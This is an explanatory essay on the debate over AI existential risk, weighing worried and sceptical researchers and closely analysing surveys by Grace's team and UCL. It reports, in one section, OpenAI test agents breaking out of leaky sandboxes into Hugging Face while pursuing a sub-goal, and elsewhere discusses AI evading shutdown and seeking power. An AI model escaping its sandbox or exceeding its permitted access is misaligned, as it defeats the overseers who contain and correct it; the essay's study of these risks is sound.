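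The comparison with evolution is suggestive, but dog breeding may be a closer match because AI developers work deliberately. They choose what to reward, test the result and can train the system again. Breeders produced dogs that are very good with people, but they were much smarter than the dogs, an advantage developers may not have over future AI systems.

### Keeping control of something smarter

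Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Soares all stress that nobody has a tested method for controlling an AI smarter than its controllers. Hubinger similarly thinks Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The lack of a tested method is to be expected, since no superintelligence exists to test one on. Engineers in 1925 had no tested method for making jet airliners safe either, and the field later learned how from decades of flights and crashes.

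After each of those crashes, engineers were still around to study the wreck. The worried side doubts this would be true after a superintelligence's first serious failure. Sceptics expect weaker systems to fail first, in similar ways and with damage society can bear, so that engineers can fix the faults before the stakes get that high. This is probably the most important disagreement between the two camps, because it concerns whether the usual way of making technology safe will work here.

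Newport thinks the danger is much narrower than either camp makes it sound. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that runs in a loop. The program sends a language model a description of the goal and the current situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, and repeats. Millions of software developers use such agents without trouble. He notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents.

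He thinks the agents to worry about are those that have hacking tools, use a model without its usual guardrails, face few or no checks on what they may do, and run unsupervised for hours or days. He proposes stopping work that makes such agents more powerful, and believes Anthropic and OpenAI could do so with almost no effect on their expected revenue.

That last claim is hard to believe. Businesses have good reason to want agents that can work for days unsupervised, because supervision is expensive, and AI companies want such agents for their own research. Newport would remove the hacking tools and restore the checks, which would help. But it is harder to distinguish a useful independent agent from a dangerous one than his list suggests.

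Competition also matters to the worried researchers' argument because it could keep companies from preventing even an avoidable danger. A company that spends an extra year on safety may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Competition also gives companies a reason to make their models safer, since customers don't want agents that delete their files. But customers can only punish faults they notice, and they wouldn't notice any in a model that behaves well until it is far more capable.

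Few sceptics dispute that the companies are racing. Newport accuses them of it in much the same terms that Coxon used when he resigned. Newport also agrees with Yudkowsky that somebody should stop them, though he wants to stop one kind of product, while Yudkowsky wants to stop superintelligence altogether.

### From a dangerous machine to no survivors

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised the AI industry for years and thinks it is already doing harm. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about Coxon's suggestion that humans might be gone in five years. He thinks some of what Coxon said is true and some is speculative, and that constant talk about the end of the world has made things worse. Sceptics like Marcus want the missing explanation of how a superintelligence, even one with a motive, would kill all eight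 billion people. Humans live on every continent, on remote islands and in submarines, and even a terrible pandemic would probably miss some of them.

Soares argues that AI could kill people without having a motive to. He told Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Similarly, a town that floods a valley to make a reservoir can kill the animals living there without having anything against them.

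"AI 2027" describes one way AI could cause human extinction. In one of its two endings, an AI spreads biological weapons through major cities in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with that passage as an example of a scenario he doesn't find credible. A story this specific is almost certainly wrong in its details, as its authors would presumably admit. But errors in the details wouldn't refute the general claim that AI could cause extinction, just as someone can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves.

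The chess comparison has a weakness, however. The rules of chess allow one player to win completely, but the two sides disagree partly about whether the physical world allows one actor to kill every human. If it doesn't, no amount of intelligence would make it possible. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against extinction, especially by 2030, but much weaker against disempowerment.

### The case for a slow change

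Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals, because those places have the most rules and people there are the most cautious.

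On this view there will be time for ordinary safety engineering. Without solving alignment first, people can limit what an AI system has permission to do, monitor it and install independent mechanisms that cut it off when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people can decide how much power to give AI. They think an AI that took instructions literally enough to wreck the world carrying them out would fail at much smaller jobs long before anyone trusted it with a big one.

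Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals will be slow to adopt AI. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams divides the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: that recursive self-improvement will begin soon, that it will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Evidence about factories and hospitals bears mainly on the third claim. It may not apply to the first two, because an AI company can adopt its own model the day it is ready, without waiting for a regulator or persuading a sceptical customer. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and hospitals were still testing it in 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about adoption, but that might not matter much.

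The worst scenarios also don't require AI to be widely adopted. Someone could use it to design a pathogen, or an agent could break out of a test, whether or not the public had accepted the technology. The Princeton argument is stronger against the idea that a superintelligence could do whatever it liked once it existed, because such a system would still need laboratories, factories and people's cooperation for a while.

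### One break-in, two readings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI was supposed to keep them in sandboxes, isolated environments for testing, but LeCun said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and called such incidents "totally preventable". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

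Worried researchers see the same event as a small case of instrumental convergence. METR investigated it in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had told them to attack another company, but they did it because it seemed useful for their task.

These readings are compatible. The agents were able to get out because their sandboxes were bad, and they did so because they were pursuing a useful sub-goal. The *International AI Safety Report* includes both kinds of explanation. It describes loss of control as depending on what AI systems can do, whether they tend to use those abilities to escape oversight, and whether people deploy them where that would matter. LeCun was talking about how people deployed the agents, while Hinton and Bengio worry more about the tendency to escape oversight. The report also notes that some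 experts find a loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe.

Simple arithmetic shows why the break-in changed so few minds. Suppose someone thinks such an incident was twice as likely if the worried side is right as if it is wrong. If they gave the worried side a 10% chance of being right before the break-in, they should now give it about 18%. If they started at 0.1%, they should move to about 0.2%. Someone who believes, as LeCun seems to, that sloppy security would have produced the incident whichever side is right has no reason to change their estimate.

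### Whether the sceptics simply don't know the arguments

Some safety researchers suspect that their critics have never studied the case for worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by surveying 111 people who work or do research in AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded.

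The experts' opinions fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree with one set of statements, and those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree with another.

| Statement | Cluster | Share of all respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | Controllable tool | 37% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | Controllable tool | 43% |
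| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | Controllable tool | 35% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | Uncontrollable agent | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Uncontrollable agent | 77% |

The apparent consensus of 77% (78% in the paper's abstract) is on a rather mild statement, that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought that people overstate these risks, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can easily think that catastrophe deserves researchers' concern and that the loudest warnings are exaggerated.

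Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from safety research, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew the ideas tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

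Most of these links are fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23 squared).

Even a strong link between knowledge and belief wouldn't show who is right. People who know a lot about viruses may worry more about pandemics because they understand the danger. People who know a lot of astrological vocabulary are also more likely to believe in astrology, but their belief came first and led them to read about it. A survey taken at one moment would find the same pattern in both cases.

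The sample makes this worse because most of the safety researchers came from a single programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the study. There were very few of them, perhaps only seven, judging by the average scores in the paper. People who join a safety fellowship are likely to be worried already, and once there they learn the terms Field asked about. Their answers would strengthen the link between familiarity and concern whether or not the concern is justified.

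Sceptics could also use the result against the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. LeCun might say that they are worried because they don't understand how these systems work, but that inference would be no better than the other one.

Field ran one test that comes closer to showing cause and effect. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the small shift towards concern could have been chance. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main reason experts disagree, reading one by Russell should have had more effect, although participants spent only five minutes reading.

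### Weeks of debate

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent weeks debating, reading each other's arguments and looking for future events that would change their minds.

By the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe before 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from about 250 times at the start. Existential catastrophe here includes extinction and a collapse so deep that humanity never recovers, but not disempowerment in which billions of people live on.

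The two groups roughly agreed on how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. These sceptics, unlike Newport, therefore disagree with the worried group almost entirely about what would happen afterwards. If we use the three remaining claims in Bensinger and colleagues' chain as a rough guide, the worried group's 20% corresponds to giving each claim a chance of about 61%, and the sceptics' 0.12% to about 11%. That is still a big disagreement, but it seems much less strange than the 170-fold gap between their overall estimates.

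Some of the disagreement was also about timing. When asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Many of the sceptics expected serious trouble eventually, but thought it would come slowly and that people would respond along the way.

The remaining disagreement seemed to the researchers to come from a difference in how people approach such questions in general. Because threats to a whole species are rare, the sceptics started with a low estimate of the risk and wanted strong evidence before moving far from it. The worried participants thought the historical record would be a poor guide once something more capable than humans arrived. Arguments about AI won't easily settle this difference, because each side will judge them by its own standard.

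The participants looked for evidence that both sides would accept. Their best question was whether an evaluation group such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

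## What the largest repeated survey of AI researchers found

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts in Berkeley, California, has surveyed thousands of people about the future of AI, compared with the 22 who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates and the 111 who responded to Field. She ran her Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, changing it little between rounds so that she could compare the answers. The 2023 round is the main source of the claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction, although the question covered more than extinction.

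The 2024 results don't seem to be out, though Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that they were "coming soon". The newest published answers therefore date from October 2023, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before any of the 2026 resignations.

Some of those answers already look dated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. An OpenAI model has already solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. That alone doesn't make the forecast unreasonable, since a 50% chance by 2050 allows for an early success, but the same people would probably answer differently today.

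### How the 2023 round worked

Grace's team started with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 replied, or 15%. The 2022 round got 738 replies, from people who had published at two of the conferences.

The team offered each respondent $50, or a donation of the same value, for a survey that took about 16 minutes. In an earlier test, a small group offered money had replied substantially more often than a group offered nothing. The team also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong opinions about risk would have no special reason to take part. However, it named some of the organisers and linked to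 earlier rounds, so recipients could have guessed more about the topic.

No respondent saw every question. Each estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, for example, and received one of three versions of a question about extinction. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference between the groups' answers should come from the wording or from chance. Of all respondents, 95% answered one of the three versions, but some readers saw that only 655 people had answered a particular version and wrongly assumed that the others had skipped the question.

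A peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out under the same title in October 2025. It gives more detail about who responded but includes no newer answers. Bengio and Hendrycks are among the respondents who let the team publish their names.

### The extinction questions

In all three versions, respondents estimated the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit. Nearly all respondents also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good"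 to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Cause or outcome | Time limit | Replies | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | None | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

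All of these figures cover disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace included disempowerment because she was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. She concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She suspects the share may be low, since some respondents commented on other dangers. The distinction can matter a lot, as Christiano estimated that irreversible damage to humanity's future was more than twice as likely as most people dying.

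Newspapers mostly ignored the distinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. An accurate headline would have needed to mention disempowerment, and would probably have reached fewer readers.

The shortest time limit in the survey's extinction questions is a century, so the results can't confirm or contradict Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years.

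### Why the mean is three times the median

The median answer to the first version of the question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. A few high answers can produce a gap like this. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.4%. Without the two highest answers, the mean would fall to 5.5%.

The median of 5% describes a researcher in the middle of the field, while the mean of 16% is raised by a minority who are very worried. Both are correct summaries of the same 1,321 replies, so campaigners can quote either one, depending on how alarming a figure they want.

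The median also has a weakness here, because people like round numbers and a few changed answers can move it from one to the next. In the first version, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. If another three or four in every hundred had chosen 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. This is roughly what happened in the second version, where 51% gave at least 10%, so the two groups of respondents were not as different as medians of 5% and 10% suggest.

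### What else the respondents thought

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

About 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. But 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Field found a similar mix of opinions.

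Respondents were also split on the steps of the extinction argument. When Grace and colleagues presented the argument that recursive self-improvement could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly right. Grace and colleagues also listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them, "take actions to attain power", was less likely than not, whereas 82% expected systems that find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

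When asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% of respondents chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That survey seems to have used a different sample and different questions, so the two results can't show how much opinion has changed. A shift towards favouring a slowdown since 2023 would hardly be surprising, though.

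The average respondent, unlike Hinton and Bengio, apparently didn't become more worried as AI improved. In 2022 the respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, the date had moved up to 2047. Yet the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median for that question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Answers to the first two versions of the extinction question barely changed between 2022 and 2023. The missing 2024 results, or a survey taken now, would therefore not necessarily show higher estimates of risk.

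### How much the wording matters

The second version of the extinction question describes a narrower event than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but respondents gave it a mean probability of 19.4%, against 16.2% for the broader one. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, and one that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 round had a similar gap.

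Psychologists have often seen people rate a specific story as more likely than the general event that contains it, perhaps because the story is easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking what would happen if humans had already lost control. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but respondents as a group gave the specific outcome a higher probability than the general one, so they can't have calculated very carefully.

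The separate question about long-run outcomes has the opposite problem. The mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, well below the 14 to 19% from the direct questions, although many of the same people answered both. The estimate should be higher than those, because the category is at least as broad as extinction and disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that very powerful machines would exist. It was probably lower because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes reserve some of it for the good ones.

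Answers about dates varied even more with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance in 17. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for doing every task, although occupations consist of tasks and the two dates should be close. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

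In the most extreme example, from a different study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'.

Grace doubts that AI researchers would react in the same way, though the 5% would be meaningless if they did. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see how they would end up at 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can't all be clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once.

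Her argument works for people who had a tiny number in mind, but not for people who had no number in mind, for whom 5% may have meant "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace treats the answers as rough estimates and doesn't recommend acting on the exact figures, which seems right. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers don't consider the risk negligible, but poor evidence for 5% over 2% or 15%.

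### Complaints about the questions and the funders

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

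Dietterich is right that the assumption is contestable, but it can't explain the high numbers. The three direct questions don't include it, and the question that does, about long-run outcomes, had the lowest mean and the smallest share of respondents answering 10% or more.

A broader version of his complaint is that asking about extinction at all puts the idea into people's heads. Grace replies that the public ought to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She also points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Eighty-six percent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered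 viruses.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it had participants speculate about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI would be able to do. This is the better criticism, because someone worried about terrorists with an AI-designed virus and someone worried about a runaway superintelligence could both answer 10%, yet a government would need to do quite different things to reassure them. The version of the question about losing control does briefly name a route to extinction, but there's no matching version about misuse.

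Open Philanthropy funded the survey, and the journal version of the paper also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to try to do the most good and pays for a lot of work on AI risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied the movement, said that some people in AI resent its influence on the field's concerns.

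Grace answers that funding for this kind of survey is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to the respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if she wanted a biased result. She also says she has written at length about the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct.

Easy funding is a slightly awkward defence, since the money may be easy to get because the funders care about this subject. But it's hard to see how the funders could have changed the answers. The team registered its analysis plan before the survey and has published the questions and the anonymised replies, so critics can redo the calculations. Funders are more likely to have influenced the choice of topic, since somebody who mainly cared about discrimination or privacy would have written a different survey.

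### The people who didn't answer

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey think differently from those who don't. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, didn't answer this one. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted people who get less email or are keen to be heard, and who are therefore more junior. She also criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

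Grace's team looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as invited researchers in general. Mitchell was right about that, but it hardly affected the result. Among respondents with that many citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field.

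Industry staff were the most under-represented group, 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but they gave the same median as academics. People in Asia also replied less often. Respondents who had studied there gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment, 10%, so a perfectly balanced sample might have shown slightly more worry.

These checks can only detect differences that show up in public records. Two professors with similar careers and the same age and number of citations may disagree completely about AI, and the one who finds the subject silly may be the one who doesn't answer the survey.

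AI Impacts has a good answer to one form of this worry, that sceptics opened the survey, saw the word "extinction" and left. Only 492 people looked at the questions and answered none. Even on the extreme assumption that all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome no chance, 49% of the enlarged group would still have given it at least 5%, instead of 58%. The median would fall just below 5%.

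Most of the people who didn't respond never opened the survey. A 15% response rate isn't bad for this kind of work. One analysis of online surveys suggests a rate of about 10% for invitation lists this large, and a later University College London survey of AI researchers got 4%. But a sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal, so it's worth working out what the survey shows without assuming anything about the other 85%.

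About 15% of the researchers invited replied, and about half of them put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more. Those respondents make up about 7.5% of everyone invited. Any number of the 85% who didn't reply could share their view, from none to all, so the survey shows only that between about 7.5% and 92.5% of those invited hold it.

That range is almost useless, but even its lower end amounts to nearly 1,400 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace says people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey refutes this whatever the other researchers think.

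Narrowing the range requires assuming how strongly researchers' opinions affected whether they replied. The table shows how strong that effect would have to be for different true shares.

| True share of those invited who would say 5% or more | Response rate among them | Response rate among the rest | How much likelier the worried were to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 100% | 8% | 12 times |
| 15% | 50% | 9% | 6 times |
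| 33% | 22.5% | 11% | 2 times |
| 50% | 15% | 15% | Equally likely |

The first row is very hard to believe, because it requires every worried researcher to have opened and answered an email about "the future of AI progress" that didn't mention risk. A factor of two is much easier to accept, since working in industry seems to have made a difference of roughly that size. In that case, about a third of the invited researchers would put the risk at 5% or more, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%. So the headline number could easily be too high, but concern about the risk would be rare only if the pattern of replies were strange.

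In 2024 Grace's team added a link where people could explain why they weren't taking the survey. The team sent tens of thousands of invitations, and 12 people used the link. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people are far too few for an estimate, and those who explain why they ignore surveys may not be typical of those who ignore them, but the two answers do show that some sceptics stay away on purpose. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the additional respondents think differently, which would be a far better test.

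### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

Her best evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the 5% comes from respondents who had shown little interest in the subject. The survey included a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal".

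People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey because of it. Leaving out committed safety researchers did not lower the median, which suggests they had not pushed it up. Only about 10% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", so there were too few enthusiasts to dominate the sample.

This comparison still includes only people who replied. Researchers who had thought little about the subject because they considered it nonsense may not have responded, and we can't infer their views from the answers of the indifferent people who did.

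Both versions of the paper probably contain an error in a table comparing respondents who had thought a lot about AI with those who had thought little. The table reports that 71% of the first group gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of the second. But another table puts the first group's median at 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them were above 10%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%. The table with the 71% figure also reports that 41% of the first group gave more than 10% to an extremely good outcome. If the 71% and 41% were accidentally swapped, the figures are consistent, and the real difference in worry is 41% against 34%. That gap is small, and it may exist because worry led people to think about AI, rather than the reverse.

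Answers from researchers who had thought little about the question help to show that the sample wasn't full of activists, but only because these respondents had no developed view. One of the options was illustrated with the words "I can't remember thinking about this". A researcher who picks that option knows a great deal about machine learning, but may know no more than any other intelligent person about whether it could lead to extinction. Using these answers to defend the 5% against claims of bias makes it harder to present the same figure as the considered judgement of experts.

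## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of researchers to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The most common worry was malicious use, mentioned in about 11% of answers. Only about 3% mentioned existential risk, which seems hard to reconcile with Grace's survey, where the median respondent gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance.

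The paper came out in March 2026, but the team at University College London (UCL) collected the answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Many of the results had already appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The answers are two years older than the Hugging Face break-in. Tech Brew pointed out in *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* that they also predate reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

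### Who answered

The team started from 43,325 papers posted to four AI sections of an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed a random 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment. The list was broader than Grace's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so staff at frontier companies can only have been a small part of the sample.

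The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses (4.3%).

O'Donovan and colleagues describe their 7.6% response rate as in line with the 8% in an earlier survey of AI scientists, which Bao (2022) describes in detail in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. But Bao counted only people who had completed at least 80% of the questions, and left bounced emails out of the total. Including them would lower Bao's rate to about 6.6%, and the fairest UCL figure to compare with it is 5.3%.

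A low response rate matters less here than it did for Grace's median. If researchers whose main worry is existential risk were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6% instead of 3.4%. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 1.7%. In both cases, most researchers would name something else as their main worry.

### Sorting 3,718 answers

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote something in the free-text box. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer on this as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement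 shaped the categories.

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People using AI to do harm on purpose | 10.6% |
| Misuse | People using AI wrongly or inappropriately | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing human workers | 7.1% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results from AI systems | 4.5% |
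| Privacy | AI exposing or exploiting private information | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Nothing | No worries about AI | 1.4% |
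| Disempowerment | People losing agency or meaning because of automation | 1.0% |

The shares in the full list add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into roughly 1.4 categories. Many people evidently named more than one concern, although the question asked for one. The 3.4% therefore includes people who mentioned existential risk alongside something else, and the share who would put it first could be slightly lower.

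However, the existential risk category is narrow. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which Grace's question would have covered, but the UCL team counted that answer under disempowerment. If we combine existential risk, disempowerment, alignment and control, advanced AI and safety, the total is between 4% and 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one of these categories. At 12%, the combined group would rank slightly ahead of malicious use.

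But a fair comparison would combine the other categories too, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, these researchers worried more about what people would do with AI than about AI escaping human control.

Some of the malicious use that respondents had in mind could in principle cause extinction. But Karanam found that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so there's no way to tell how many were thinking of engineered viruses and how many of fake invoices. The paper's example of misuse comes from someone who said they weren't worried about a superintelligence going rogue.

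Respondents' main worries also varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches humans at most tasks, is inevitable. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that it is and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed.

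O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, as a normal technology. That fits the list of worries, but it is slightly odd given that half of the researchers think AGI is bound to arrive. The survey didn't define AGI or ask when it would come, so perhaps many of them thought it was a long way off.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

A researcher might be certain that AI is already spreading misinformation, think there is a 60% chance it will put millions out of work, and give extinction a 5% chance. Asked for one worry, this researcher may well type "misinformation". If a hundred researchers answered this way, the median estimate of extinction risk in Grace's survey would be 5%, and the share naming extinction as their top worry in UCL's would be 0%. If a hundred others gave extinction only a 0.5% chance but couldn't stop thinking about it,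 the median would be 0.5% and the share would be 100%.

The two surveys used different samples, though some people probably answered both. If the two groups think alike, about 50 in every 100 researchers give extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance, and about 3 name existential risk as their main worry. That means about 47 or more in every 100 give it at least a 5% chance but name something else as their main worry.

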